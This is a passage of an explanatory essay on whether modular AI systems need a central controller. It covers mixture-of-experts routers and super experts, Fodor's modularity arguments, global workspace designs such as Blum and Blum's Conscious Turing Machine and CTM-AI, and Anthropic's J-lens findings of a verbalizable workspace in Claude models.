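| 10 super experts out of 15,677 | DeepSeek-R1 | Average on five hard reasoning tests falls from 75.6 to 1.8 |
| Standing committee of one layer | DeepSeek-V2-Lite | Correct exam answers fall from 39 per cent to between 3 and 12 per cent |
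| 7 of the 8 active experts, early and middle layers | OLMoE | Probability of the correct next token falls by less than 8 per cent on average |
| 7 of the 8 active experts, last layer | OLMoE | The same probability falls by about 35 per cent |

The super experts are the best candidates for something central, since a model can hardly work without them, but their job has almost nothing to do with what a text is about. Because attention weights add up to one, an attention operation that finds nothing relevant must still put the weight somewhere harmless. It goes to a few tokens called attention sinks, often including the first token. Super experts produce the huge numbers that make these tokens work as sinks. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) reports that sink tokens get especially high scores for the super experts, while other tokens spread more evenly over all the experts. Su and colleagues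 also found the same super experts whatever kind of text they used. The super experts thus do more to keep the model running than to coordinate its work.

The committee result is hard to reconcile with the small effects in OLMoE's early and middle layers, but the methods differ. Engmann and colleagues disturbed a single token, leaving the model's work on the other tokens intact. Wang, Xu and colleagues suppressed their committees while the model answered whole questions, and the model gave no answer more than a third of the time. They didn't compare this with suppressing an equal number of other heavily used experts, so their experiment can't show that the committee in particular matters.

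Heavy use of an expert is a poor guide to its importance. Engmann and colleagues tested four statistics that engineers use to find unimportant experts, including how often the router picks each one. They tried each statistic in five layers of each of three models, and none of the 60 combinations reliably predicted which active expert a token needed more. The super experts and the committees don't seem to coincide, since none of Qwen3's three super experts belongs to the committee that Wang and Xu's group list for one of its early layers.

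### The router as Fodor's assigner

Fodor argued that a mind can't consist only of specialists, because something more general has to recognise each problem before a specialist can start on it. A router looks like an obvious candidate for this general part, because it receives every token in its layer and so a wider range of inputs than any one expert.

But a router does very little of the recognising. In the "bank" example, attention had already done the harder job of turning the two meanings into different vectors, and the router only had to compare numbers. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick prove more generally that tokens with sufficiently similar vectors must get similar scores, because a router is a linear map.

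Fodor's argument then applies to whatever determines which experts a token is sent to. In a transformer, this is all the earlier layers, including their experts. When the experts in layer 5 process a token, they change the vector that the router in layer 6 uses. Recognition and specialist work therefore alternate, whereas Fodor assumed that recognition has to come first. The first router can rely mostly on the word itself, and later routers can draw finer distinctions from what earlier layers have added. The regress ends with a crude first sorting, so no part has to understand the whole problem at the start.

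A mixture of experts isn't made only of specialists, because its attention operations handle text on every subject. So Fodor was partly right. Something general is necessary, or at least present, but it is a way of moving information that repeats in every layer.

His argument also assumes that the specialists have fixed jobs before any problem arrives, as a module for detecting cheats does. The experts in a language model develop their specialities during training, from the tokens the router sends them. *Mixture of Experts in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, reports that routers with fixed random weights can do as well as trained ones. A consistent rule for dividing up tokens may be enough, since the experts can adapt to whatever they receive.

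A router is therefore closer to a selector, since it only compares strengths. Unlike the switch in models of the basal ganglia, it calculates the strengths itself, and its matrix contains some information about which tokens suit which experts. But it chooses which networks will process a token, not what the system will do. It gives the chosen experts no instructions and has no information about the consequences of choosing them. Some designs reverse the choice. *Routing in Sparsely-gated Language Models responds to Context* (2024) describes "expert choice" routing, in which each expert takes the tokens that score highest for it.

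### Whether the experts are modules

Fodor's main test for a module is encapsulation. Taken literally, this describes an expert well, because an expert uses only its own weights and the vector it receives, and has no access to the other experts in its layer. But attention and earlier experts may already have added the date of the meeting, the budget and the host's preference for video calls to that vector. An expert can use anything in the vector, whereas Fodor's visual module can't use what the viewer knows about the two lines, so the expert's encapsulation has little effect.

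Fodor's requirement that a module's inner workings be hidden from the rest of the system fits better. Only the weighted sum of the experts' outputs is added to the residual stream. Later layers don't receive the intermediate steps or any label showing which expert contributed what.

Training also makes the experts depend on one another. Jacobs and colleagues found that if a system adds its experts' outputs, each expert learns to correct whatever error the others leave, so a change in one alters the job of all the rest. To avoid this, they scored each expert as if it had to give the whole answer alone. Current language models add the outputs of several experts and train the whole network at once, which brings the problem back. Removing most of the active experts from OLMoE's early and middle layers also does so little harm that those experts can hardly all be doing separate, necessary jobs.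 An expert that closes LaTeX brackets is a module in the broader sense of a part that does a specialised job largely on its own, but many other experts may not be.

### The integration requirement and the single-part claim

A mixture of experts can meet the integration requirement about as well as an ordinary transformer can. Any earlier token can change the vector at a later position, and so change which experts the router chooses and what those experts compute. Attention and the residual stream make this possible, so dividing the feed-forward networks into experts doesn't prevent it.

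The routing experiments provide little evidence on the separate question of whether the right considerations actually have an effect. They mostly concern the meanings of words and the subjects of texts, whereas the integration requirement concerns purposes. Olson and colleagues come closest, with a test in which DeepSeek-R1 tuned a reactor in a simulated laboratory. Tokens that express doubt about the current strategy, such as "Wait" and "probably", tended to go to similar experts, and they conclude that experts also specialise in kinds of reasoning. However, experts 15, 89 and 90 recur in their lists for words grouped with "hypothesis", "consider" and "work", a pattern that a standing committee in that layer would also produce. A better test would change one fact that affects the goal, such as whether the meeting is a video call, and check whether the model's plan changes and which experts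 the change depends on.

None of this supports the single-part claim. A router has one vector and no record of the other routers' choices, and an expert has the same vector and runs only when a router picks it. These studies remove only one or a few experts at a time, so they could miss a controller made up of many experts in different layers. But such a controller would be a distributed system, so it would hardly be the single part that the claim requires.

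A better candidate for the defender is the vector at the last position, from which the model calculates its next token. By the later layers, it might contain everything relevant about the trip. Even then, it would be a shared medium, like the common itinerary, and would direct nothing by itself. Some of its contents may still have a special role, as the reports of a J-space suggest, but we can't determine that from the routers and experts.

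## What changes when modules share a global workspace?

In a mixture of experts, every active expert adds its results to the residual stream, and no rule reserves that stream for the most important information. A global workspace does reserve its limited space this way, by making modules compete for it before their information is broadcast. Psychologists developed the idea to explain consciousness, but engineers can also test it as a way for specialised parts to work together, without settling whether the resulting machine is conscious.

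### The theory and its four conditions

Before global workspace theory was proposed, Allen Newell and other early AI researchers wrote programs in which separate sources of knowledge shared a workspace called a "blackboard". *Global workspace theory of consciousness* (Baars, 2005) reports that these sources could together solve problems that none of them could solve alone.

The cognitive scientist Bernard Baars had proposed in his 1988 book *A Cognitive Theory of Consciousness* that the brain works in a similar way. He compared the brain to a theatre in which a few actors perform on a lit stage for a large audience in the dark. The audience consists of specialised processes that run unconsciously and in parallel, and carry out most of the brain's processing. The stage is the workspace, and a person is conscious of whatever is on it.

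In 2001 the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache proposed that information becomes conscious when attention amplifies the activity of the neurons that represent it, until the activity spreads across much of the brain. They argued that people need consciousness to hold on to information for a while, to combine mental operations in new ways and to start an intentional action spontaneously.

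*Applying global workspace theory to the frame problem* (Shanahan and Baars, 2005) cites a brain-imaging study that fits this account. Words that people saw without noticing activated only the visual areas that process words. When people noticed the same words, regions towards the front and top of the brain also became active. The study measured how far the activity spread, which is weaker evidence about purposeful action because it doesn't show what the distant regions did with the words or whether people needed those regions to act on them.

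In 2023, Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues, who were looking for ways to assess AI systems for consciousness, divided the theory into four conditions:

1. The system has several specialised modules that can work in parallel.
2. The workspace has a limited capacity, which creates a bottleneck, so something has to select what enters.
3. Whatever is in the workspace is available to every module.
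4. The selection depends on the workspace's current state, so the system can call on one module after another in the course of a complex task.

Suppose the builders of the travel system give its four parts one line of text that they can all read. In each round, any part may offer a message with a score between 0 and 1, and the highest-scoring message goes on the line. The host has just moved the meeting from Thursday to Tuesday.

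| Round | Best two offers, with scores | Message on the line |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Calendar: the meeting is now on Tuesday (0.9). Flight: the Wednesday fare has dropped by 8 euros (0.3) | The meeting is now on Tuesday |
| 2 | Flight: there is a Monday flight for 280 euros (0.8). Writing: the host expects her on Wednesday (0.6) | There is a Monday flight for 280 euros |
| 3 | Budget: the trip would cost 610 euros, and the limit is 600 (0.9). Writing: as before (0.6) | The trip would cost 610 euros |
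| 4 | Flight: there is a later Monday flight for 255 euros (0.8). Writing: as before (0.6) | There is a later Monday flight for 255 euros |
| 5 | Budget: the trip would cost 585 euros (0.7). Writing: as before (0.6) | The trip would cost 585 euros |

The flight part can now buy the ticket, and in the next round the writing part's message about the host finally wins. The system meets all four conditions. The fourth is easiest to see in round 2, because an hour earlier the flight part would have given a Monday flight a score close to zero. Each message changes what the parts offer next, so the system works through the problem in a sensible order that no part planned. It does so only because the scores are sensible. If the flight part had kept offering the 8-euro saving with a score of 0.95, the traveller would have missed her meeting.

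### A reply to Fodor's version of the frame problem

Gathering all the information in one part of a system doesn't identify the facts that matter, as Dennett's robots showed. Shanahan and Baars think the difficulty comes from assuming a single central process that goes through its information one item at a time, while the modules stay idle until it queries them. They find this assumption in Fodor's work and call the design of Dennett's robot absurd.

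Shanahan and Baars first ask why a large number of beliefs should be an obstacle. A computer can find any one of a billion sorted records in about 30 steps, because each comparison halves the number that remain. So Fodor can't show that searching a person's beliefs is impossible just by claiming that there are far too many of them. He could reply that nobody can sort beliefs by relevance beforehand, since a fact about clay became relevant to dinosaurs only when someone found the connection. Shanahan and Baars accept that the brain doesn't store beliefs in a sorted list and still needs some way to find the relevant ones.

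Their solution is to ask how relevant information reaches a central process, instead of how the process finds it. In their example, a person sees an elephant in an inkblot. A central process would have to try a face, then a butterfly, and so on until it reached an elephant. In a workspace system, a specialised process that detects elephant shapes is always running. When an inkblot has the right shape, this process produces a strong signal and wins the competition for the workspace, which sends its result to all the others. No process has to go through the thousands of things that the inkblot doesn't resemble.

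Shanahan and Baars examine computer models of analogy because it was Fodor's favourite example of thinking that draws on unrelated subjects. One model, MAC/FAC, makes a quick, rough comparison between the current problem and everything in memory, then compares the few best matches in detail. If each memory has its own processor, the rough comparison takes no longer with a million memories than with a hundred. Shanahan and Baars prefer another model, LISA, which searches memory in parallel but works out the analogy in small steps, much as a workspace handles one item at a time. However, they concede that other parallel designs would suit MAC/FAC just as well. Much of the time saved therefore comes from having many processors, and a workspace is only one way to organise them.

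A workspace would help with the traveller's dog. Suppose the travel system also has a part that looks after arrangements at home. When the workspace broadcasts the new date, this part can detect that nobody will be there to feed the dog on Monday night. The calendar part doesn't need any information about the dog, and no planner has to check every belief for consequences.

But broadcasting deals with only half of Fodor's problem. It lets any fact bear on any belief, because a new fact reaches every part that might use it. It helps less with deciding how much each fact should count. Suppose the home part gives the dog a score of 0.6 and the flight part gives the last seat on Monday a score of 0.7. Whether the seat should come first depends on whether a neighbour has a key, how soon the seat will sell and how important the meeting is. Neither part has all this information, but the competition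 treats their scores as if they were on the same scale.

Shanahan and Baars suggest that each process could rate its own relevance, and a central mechanism could then pick the process with the highest rating. This mechanism relies on good ratings because the individual processes, rather than a central one, now assess how much each fact matters.

A workspace can also miss a problem that arises from two facts that seem unimportant separately. Suppose the packing part has recorded that the traveller's case of samples weighs 12 kilos, and the flight part has recorded that the Monday airline allows only 10. Each fact is routine, so both get low scores. If either were shared in the workspace, the other part could detect the conflict before the traveller got to the airport.

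Shanahan and Baars's paper supports the claim that a system can use relevant facts without having a single part that searches through all the facts. This is narrower than their conclusion that the workspace dissolves the frame problem, but it is still a good answer to anyone who uses the frame problem to argue for a central controller.

### A tournament for one place

Messages are now weighed by their scores and by the competition that compares them, so the details of that competition matter. *A Theory of Consciousness from a Theoretical Computer Science Perspective* (Blum and Blum, 2021) specifies one exactly. Its Conscious Turing Machine is an abstract design with more than ten million processors and a short-term memory that holds a single item. Blum and Blum limit the memory to one item partly so that all the processors focus on the same information. At every tick of a clock, each processor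 scores an item for importance and enters it in a knockout tournament. The winner goes into the short-term memory, which sends it to every processor.

In each match between two items with scores *a* and *b*, the first item wins with probability *a*/(*a* + *b*). The winner moves up a level and carries the sum of both scores.

Suppose four processors enter items with scores of 4, 3, 2 and 1, and the first two items compete in the first round. The item with score 4 wins that match with probability 4/7. If it wins, it enters the final with the match's combined score of 7, against 3 from the other match, and wins with probability 7/10. Its chance of reaching the short-term memory is therefore (4/7)(7/10) = 0.4, which is its share of the four scores. If it starts against the item with score 1 instead, its chance is (4/5)(5/10), which is also 0.4.

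The same thing happens in a tournament of any size. If *s* is an item's score and *S*₁, *S*₂, …, *S*ₕ are the totals of the larger and larger groups it belongs to as it moves up, its chance of winning is

(*s*/*S*₁) × (*S*₁/*S*₂) × … × (*S*ₕ₋₁/*S*ₕ) = *s*/*S*ₕ

All the totals cancel except the last, which is the sum of every score in the tournament, so a processor's position does not affect its chance of winning. This requires each winner to carry the summed scores into the next match. If winners carried only their own scores, the item with score 4 would win about 41 per cent of the time after starting against the 3, and about 49 per cent after starting against the 1.

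The theorem applies only if the measure that decides the matches is additive, meaning that the value for a pair is the sum of the two items' values. Blum and Blum give an example of a non-additive measure, in which scores are positive for good news and negative for bad, and the value for a pair is the size of their sum, ignoring its sign. Suppose someone spots a ten-dollar bill (+100) and then sees another person pick it up (−100). If these two items meet in the first round, their total is 0, and the winner is certain to lose its next match, even to items with scores of 2 and 4. The two most important items in the tournament would have no chance of reaching the short-term memory. Blum and Blum avoid this by using measures such as the sum of the scores' sizes, ignoring their signs, and they refer readers to their earlier paper, *A Theoretical Computer Science Perspective on Consciousness*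 (2020), for the proofs.

With ten million processors and ten ticks a second, an item needs about 2.3 seconds to get through the tournament and reach the short-term memory. If ten items could meet in each match instead of two, it would need about 0.7 seconds.

### Whether the machine has a central executive

Baars's theatre has a director as well as actors and an audience. Blum and Blum remove the director, which they call the central executive, arguing that the processors can supply any instructions, questions and answers it would have given. The theorem partly supports this by showing that no processor gains power from its place in the tournament. The short-term memory doesn't direct anything either, since it only stores an item and sends it out.

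One processor in the 2021 design nevertheless looks rather like a central controller. It builds models of the machine and its surroundings, uses them to help plan actions, and connects directly to the parts that move the machine. Blum and Blum (2024), in *AI Consciousness is Inevitable*, spread this work over all the processors and describe the single model of the world as a "useful fiction". The later design fits their claim better, though its millions of partial models are difficult to keep consistent.

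To give the machine some purpose, the later design also includes special processors that monitor quantities such as fuel and temperature, and it gives every processor a built-in preference for positive values over negative ones. If the machine broadcasts an item with a sufficiently negative value, every processor that receives it must spend as much time as it can making that value less negative, even if it neglects some of its usual tasks. A warning about low fuel could therefore redirect the whole machine without any part in charge, but only because the designer decided in advance that low fuel is bad.

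Other scores come from learning. A procedure inside each processor raises its future scores if its item lost to a less valuable one, and lowers them if its item beat a more valuable one. Blum and Blum illustrate this with someone at a party who can't remember a woman's name. One processor quickly suggests that the name begins with S. Another suggests T, more slowly, and the name turns out to be Tina. The first processor then learns to score its suggestions lower, and the second learns to score its own higher.

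This works because the right name eventually becomes known. But if the traveller gets the Monday seat and has to pay a neighbour to feed the dog, no later event shows which problem deserved the higher score. The system would need a measure of how much the meeting and the dog matter to her, and learning which guesses are correct doesn't provide one.

### What happened when researchers built one

Yu, Zhao and colleagues, including both Blums, built a version of the machine from existing AI models in *CTM-AI* (2026). To detect sarcasm in a video clip, for example, one processor handles the words, another the sound and a third the pictures. Each writes an item, a short summary with questions for the others, and rates it for relevance to the user's request, for confidence and for surprise. The item's score is relevance plus confidence plus a fifth of surprise. With fewer than ten processors usually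 active, Yu and colleagues replaced the tournament with a single random draw that favours high scores. If the winning item's score is high enough, the system gives that item as its answer. Otherwise, it broadcasts the item and starts another round.

A study removed one mechanism at a time and measured the effect on sarcasm detection with F1, a score out of 100 that falls with both missed cases and false alarms. The full system scored 72.2.

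| Mechanism removed | Fall in F1 |
|---|---|
| Repeated rounds | 6.7 |
| Competition for the workspace | 5.6 |
| Direct exchanges between processors | 3.9 |
| Broadcast | 3.5 |

Although broadcast gives a global workspace its name, removing it hurt performance the least. The processors could still exchange information directly, which probably made up for some of the loss. Choosing the winner at random, instead of by the scores the processors gave themselves, lowered F1 by 5.5 points, so those scores carry useful information.

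Average relevance ratings also rose from 0.78 to 0.81 between the first and second rounds, and average confidence ratings rose from 0.71 to 0.73. Yu and colleagues take this as a sign that broadcasting helps the processors refine their answers. However, processors that have all received the same message might become more confident just because they now agree, whether or not they are right.

In another experiment, OpenAI's o3 replaced a much weaker model as the words processor, and F1 rose to 78.1. The words processor still won only 22.5 per cent of the draws, fewer than either of the other processors. It seems to have helped partly by generating better questions, such as whether a character in a clip rolls his eyes. A module can therefore influence the result a good deal without often controlling the workspace's contents.

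Yu and colleagues also compared their system with one that has a central orchestrator. Theirs did better on all four tests. It scored 72.2 against 55.6 on sarcasm, and its success rates were 62.9 per cent against 56.5 on a test of using software tools and 25.1 per cent against 16.4 on web tasks. But a single model working alone scored 71.7 on sarcasm, far above the orchestrated system, which suggests a poor orchestrator for this task more than a general weakness of central control.

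Having every processor judge relevance for itself requires many calls to the underlying model. As the number of processors went from 1 to 32 on the tool-use test, the average success rate rose from 41.8 to 62.3 per cent, but model calls per problem rose from 5.6 to 108. The last doubling, from 16 processors to 32, nearly doubled the calls and added only one percentage point. Shanahan and Baars could assume a brain with billions of neurons already running in parallel, but in an engineered system each processor that examines a message uses additional computation, even if it finds nothing relevant.

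### A workspace that helps choose its own contents

In the designs so far, each module rates its own messages. A network can instead learn through training which modules should write to the workspace. In *Coordination Among Neural Modules Through a Shared Global Workspace*, Goyal, Didolkar and colleagues (2021) built networks in which the workspace is a small set of vectors, called slots, and each module has its own vector. In their version of a transformer, each position in the input counts as a module.

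At each stage, the modules first write to the workspace:

*M* ← softmax( (*MW*q)(*RW*e)ᵀ / √*d* ) *RW*v

Here *M* contains the slots, one per row, and *R* contains the modules' vectors. The three *W*s are matrices that the network learns. Multiplying *MW*q by *RW*e compares every slot with every module, and *d* is the length of the vectors being compared. Softmax turns each slot's comparisons into weights, just as a router does with its scores. The new slot is a mixture of information from the modules in those proportions. A stricter version lets only the *k* best-matching modules write. (The full method also controls how much of a slot's old content survives.)

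Each module then reads from the workspace:

*h*ₖ ← *h*ₖ + Σⱼ *s*ₖⱼ*v*ⱼ

The vector *h*ₖ belongs to module *k*, *v*ⱼ is the information from slot *j*, and *s*ₖⱼ is the weight that module *k* gives to that slot. All modules have access to the same slots but can weight them differently. The flight module might mainly use a slot that contains the date, while the budget module might mainly use one that contains a price.

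The slots appear on both sides of the first equation, so what the workspace already contains affects what enters next. This meets the fourth condition directly. Suppose a slot contains the new date of the meeting, and its match strengths are 2 for the flight part, 1 for the budget part and 0 for the writing part. The weights are then about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the flight part contributes most. If the slot contained a price instead, the budget part might match best.

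A shared workspace can also save computation. Ordinary attention among *n* modules compares every module with every other, which takes about *n*² comparisons. A workspace with *m* slots takes *nm* comparisons to write and *nm* to read. With 8 slots, that is 1,600 comparisons instead of 10,000 for 100 modules, and 16,000 instead of a million for 1,000 modules. The workspace saves computation only when there are more than twice as many modules as slots, so it wouldn't help a travel system with four parts and eight slots. A central switch in the brain provides the same kind of saving.

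Goyal and colleagues tested the shared workspace on several tasks. They report that keeping its contents from one stage to the next and passing information through a common channel helped, compared with simply doing more pairwise attention. Language models developed since then have mostly kept direct attention between positions.

No part of this network both represents the goal and directs the other parts. The slots come closest to representing the whole, because one slot can combine information from many modules, but a slot is only a weighted mixture that each module uses in its own way. The matrices that determine what counts as a good match are learned by training on a particular task. If the task changes in a way that training didn't cover, the network may keep admitting information that mattered only for the old task.

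### A router that follows a script

Chateau-Laurent and VanRullen (2025), in *Learning to Chain Operations by Routing Information Through a Global Workspace*, used a separate component to determine what enters the workspace. They call it both a router and a controller. Their system has an input module, a module that adds one and an output module, and it adds two numbers by counting up. To add 3 to 2, it should put 2 in the workspace, increase it by one three times, and send the result to the output module. Only the last digit of the sum is kept, so 9 plus 4 gives 3.

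The router is a small network with a memory. Its only input is the instruction, such as "3", which sets how many times to add one. At each of 20 steps, the router produces three numbers, called gates, that add up to one. The gates determine how much each module contributes to the workspace and whether the output module receives the workspace's contents.

The router learned the right sequence for every problem when Chateau-Laurent and VanRullen designed the modules by hand. When the modules had to learn their functions and the inputs were handwritten digits, the system solved 90 per cent of test problems, although its router often kept adding one after it had already sent out the answer.

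The researchers then left some instructions out of the training and tested the system on those. It did better than two standard kinds of network, including a transformer, in every test except one, in which the networks trained on adding 1 to 7 and then had to add 8. It also took longer to answer when it had more to add, as one would expect if it was counting. However, the comparison favours the workspace, because in these tests its module for adding one was built by hand, while the other networks had to learn addition from examples.

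The router represents the goal only in the sense that it receives the instruction, and it controls what the modules do. But it has no access to the workspace or the second number, so it must run the same sequence for 3 plus 2 as for 3 plus 6. If an experimenter changed the digit in the workspace from 4 to 7 halfway through, the router would continue as before and the answer would be wrong by 3. Someone directing the travel system this way could order the right steps for moving a flight but couldn't respond if the new fare exceeded the budget.

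The router therefore has two of the features of a central controller but lacks the third, a representation of the whole situation. The system also fails the fourth condition, since the workspace's contents don't affect what enters it. Chateau-Laurent and VanRullen would like future versions to open the gates according to the contents of the workspace and the modules. A single router that had this information as well as the instruction, and that controlled every gate, would be a central controller. So a system can have both a global workspace and a central controller, and calling a design a workspace doesn't show which kind of control it has.

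### What sets the goal

The four designs answer the question of entry differently, and each depends on something that already determines what matters.

| Design | What decides which items enter | Does the workspace's content affect this? | Source of the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blum and Blum | Each processor's own score, and chance | Yes, because processors respond to broadcasts | In the later version, built-in gauges and values |
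| Yu and colleagues | Each processor's own ratings, and chance | Yes, because processors respond to broadcasts | The user's request, which every processor receives |
| Goyal and colleagues | The match between slots and modules | Yes, directly | Training on a task |
| Chateau-Laurent and VanRullen | The router | No | An instruction to the router |

Theorists of the human workspace face the same question. *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence in humans* (2022) describes attention as a policy for admitting information that is relevant to behaviour. Dehaene, Changeux and Naccache, quoted by Blum and Blum, write that the brain selects a stimulus for its "adequacy to current goals and attention state". Both descriptions take the goals as given. *Deep Learning and the Global Workspace Theory* (2020) leaves open how attention learns what to admit, but suggests things it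 might learn to maximise, such as reward, survival and its own progress in learning.

The argument for a central controller began with the integration requirement. A workspace can largely meet that requirement because any item that enters it can change what every module does. It fails when an item that should enter doesn't, like the weight of the traveller's case. A workspace also delivers conclusions to the parts that have to act on them, a job the argument had assigned to a director. The claim that a single part must understand the whole task doesn't follow, since the travel system worked out how to move the flight without any part that understood the trip.

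The goal still has to come from outside the competition, from a user, a designer or a training process, and then something has to keep the system working towards it. A workspace this small can't do that alone, because once the line contains a Monday flight for 280 euros, it no longer contains the traveller's reason for needing one. Every part could keep a copy of her request, but all the copies would have to change if the meeting became a video call. Alternatively, one part could store the request and put it back on the line whenever the others seemed to be losing track of it. That part would represent the goal, but it wouldn't need to understand fares or calendars, and it would have to compete for the line like any other.

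## Do language models develop a global workspace in training?

People designed the workspaces in the last section, but in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic argue that Claude developed something similar through training. They found that a small part of what the model represents is unusually easy for it to put into words, reason with and apply to many different questions. If they are right, a shared medium like the one the travel system needed can develop without anyone planning it.

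Most of the experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.5. The main results were also checked on Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and some analyses used Opus 4.6. Independent researchers can't examine the internals of these models, so they have to test the claims on other models.

### How the J-lens works

In a model's middle layers, the residual stream is a long list of unlabeled numbers. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, gives each token in the vocabulary a direction in that stream. Moving the stream in that direction makes the model more likely to produce the token, immediately or later in the text.

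To find these directions, the researchers calculate how a tiny change to the vector at one layer and position would change the vectors at the final layer, both at that position and at every later one. For tiny changes the effect is proportional to the change, so a matrix called the Jacobian can describe it. They calculate this matrix at many positions in 1,000 prompts that resemble the model's training text, and take the average:

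*J*ₗ = E[ ∂*h*(final, *t*′) / ∂*h*(*l*, *t*) ]

Here *h*(*l*, *t*) is the vector at layer *l* and position *t*, *t*′ is the same position or a later one, and E stands for the average. To read a vector *h* from layer *l*, they multiply it by *J*ₗ and then apply the model's own last steps, which rescale the result and use a fixed matrix *W* to turn it into a score for every token:

scores = softmax( *W* · norm(*J*ₗ*h*) )

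The tokens with the highest scores are the words that this vector, in an average context, inclines the model to say.

The averaging matters because a direction can promote a word in one context for reasons that have little to do with the word. Suppose that moving along one direction raises the score for "Lisbon" by 3, 2 and 4 in three prompts, an average of 3. Moving along a second direction raises it by 9 in a prompt that asks for Portugal's capital but lowers it by 5 and 4 in prompts that ask for other capitals, an average of 0. The second direction probably represents something like "name a capital city", but someone who tested only the Portugal prompt would have concluded that it represents Lisbon.

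An older method, the logit lens, leaves out *J*ₗ and applies the final matrix directly to the middle layers. This assumes that every layer represents a concept in the same way, which is roughly true of late layers but less true of earlier ones. Another method, the tuned lens, is trained to predict the model's output from its middle layers, and Gurnee and colleagues found that it tends to show the answer rather than the intermediate steps.

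The J-lens can identify only concepts that have a single token, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words. It also produces a list without grammar, so if the list contains "host", "traveller" and "visit", it doesn't show who is visiting whom.

### What counts as the J-space

Each layer has one J-lens vector for every token in the vocabulary, which is more vectors than the residual stream has dimensions. Combining enough of them could probably produce any residual-stream vector, so without a limit the J-space would include everything. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the J-space as the set of vectors that are sums of a few J-lens vectors, usually no more than 25, each with a positive weight.

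For example, if a flat map has arrows pointing north, east and south-west, someone who can combine two arrows can reach any point on the map, but someone limited to one arrow can reach only the points along three lines.

A vector's J-space component is the limited mixture that comes closest to it. That component and the remainder are both in the same list of numbers, so the J-space isn't a separate piece of the network that someone could remove.

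### Reporting a concept and reasoning with it

When the experimenters replaced Soccer with Rugby in the J-space, Claude reported that it had been thinking of rugby. The J-lens picks out directions that make the model say particular words, which makes this result less surprising. The experiment also doesn't show whether another representation of rugby would have worked just as well.

Gurnee and colleagues obtained a vector for each concept without using the lens. They recorded the model's state after a prompt such as "Tell me about rugby" and subtracted its average state for 100 other concepts. They then split each vector into its J-space component and the rest, scaled the two to the same strength, and swapped them separately. The J-space component accounted for only 6 to 7 per cent of the original vector's variance, but swapping it produced most of the effect.

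They ran a similar test on two-step questions. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model has to work out that the animal is a spider, though the word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. The J-lens showed "spider" in the middle layers. When the experimenters swapped it for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 such questions, swaps produced the intended new answer on 54 per cent of trials with Haiku 4.5 and 70 per cent with both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

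The table shows the results of splitting the vectors. The two-step results come from a separate set of 90 questions. A naming trial succeeded if the new concept became one of the model's five most likely answers, while a two-step trial succeeded only if the new answer became the most likely one.

| What the experimenters swapped | Naming a concept (% of trials) | Two-step question (% of trials) |
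|---|---|---|
| The J-lens vectors themselves | 88 | 60 |
| The J-space component of a separately obtained vector | 59 | 61 |
| The rest of that vector | 5 | 28 |
| The rest, with the concept's J-space component held at its original value | 0 | 6 |

The last row explains much of the 28 per cent in the row above. Changing the rest of the vector can change the answer, mostly because later layers then write the new concept into the J-space. When the experimenters prevented this, the effect almost disappeared.

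Gurnee and colleagues found that swapping the animal took effect about 17 per cent earlier than swapping the number, which suggests that the model uses "spider" before it has worked out the number. If the "spider" vector simply contained a little of the answer, "8", both swaps should start to work at the same depth. Similarly, when Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the J-lens showed 21, 42 and 49 at successively later layers.

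### One concept, many uses

To test for broadcast, Gurnee and colleagues made the same swap, such as replacing the representation of France with that of China, in prompts that asked about the country's capital, language and continent. The model then gave China's capital, language and continent, so the parts of the network that answer the three questions must all be able to use the same representation.

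The full experiment covered countries, months, animals and number words, with four questions for each. The swap produced the right new answer on 76 of 192 trials (40 per cent), and on 101 (53 per cent) when the experimenters doubled its strength. Most failures involved concepts that were only weakly present in the J-space before the swap. Swaps worked best for countries and worst for number words, perhaps because the model handles small numbers elsewhere or because its working representation of "three" doesn't match the direction for the token.

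The network's weights also favour the J-space. In the middle layers, the feed-forward networks responded up to about ten times as strongly to J-lens vectors as to random directions. To study how concepts move between positions in a text, Gurnee and colleagues looked at attention heads, which run in parallel within each attention operation and copy information from earlier positions. They picked out the 1 per cent of heads in these layers that copied J-lens vectors most strongly and accurately, and called them broadcast heads.

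Switching off the broadcast heads disrupted the J-space far more than the output. At the worst-affected layers, 67 per cent of the top 25 J-lens tokens stayed in the top 25, compared with 86 per cent after switching off the same number of random heads. The model's most likely next token changed at only 5 per cent of positions, compared with 2 per cent for random heads.

The effect was much larger in a task that depends on earlier J-space content. The experimenters told the model that they might have implanted a thought, added a concept such as "lightning" while it read the message, and asked what it had detected. It reported the right concept 54 per cent of the time normally and 9 per cent without the broadcast heads. These heads therefore seem to carry J-space content to the places where the model uses it.

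### Where it operates and how much it holds

Gurnee and colleagues number the layers from 0 to 100, whatever the model's actual depth. J-lens readings are mostly noise up to about layer 38. From there to about layer 92, they show concepts that often persist over several words, and in the last few layers they switch to the word the model is about to produce. The early readings may be noisy because those layers contain nothing for the lens to detect, or because the lens works poorly so far from the output.

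At a typical position in the middle layers, about 25 J-lens vectors are active, and they never account for more than 10 per cent of the residual stream's variance. The 25 vectors may represent fewer than 25 ideas, because several words can describe one thing. To measure capacity more directly, the researchers gave the model lists of 80 words. When the words were unrelated, the J-space contained only about six of the words the model had read at any point, and only one or two at any single layer.

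When all the words were animals, nearly the whole list was present after the first few, including animals the model hadn't reached yet. The model was evidently representing the category, and with it many of its members, rather than storing the items one by one. In one list that switched from animals to colours, a single colour displaced most of the animals. Similarly, if the travel system switched to an expense claim, a workspace like this might soon contain nothing about Lisbon.

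We know much less about how concepts enter the J-space. Instructions clearly have an effect. When Sonnet 4.5 was asked to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting, "orange" appeared in the J-space halfway through the word "crookedly". The question the model has to answer also matters. When it had to predict the next word of a passage, it chose an adjective, but "adjective" never appeared in the J-space. When it was asked which part of speech would come next, "adjective" appeared while it read the same passage.

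Something therefore selects information according to the task, but Gurnee and colleagues haven't identified the mechanism. Nobody knows what, if anything, in Claude serves the same purpose as the parts' scores in the travel system.

### A privileged set, a stream or a workspace

Anthropic asked outside experts to comment on the paper. *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) contains their three responses. The commentators agree that the finding is important but disagree about what it establishes. Butlin, Shiller, Plunkett and Long, who study whether AI systems could be conscious, divide the question into three claims, each stronger than the last.

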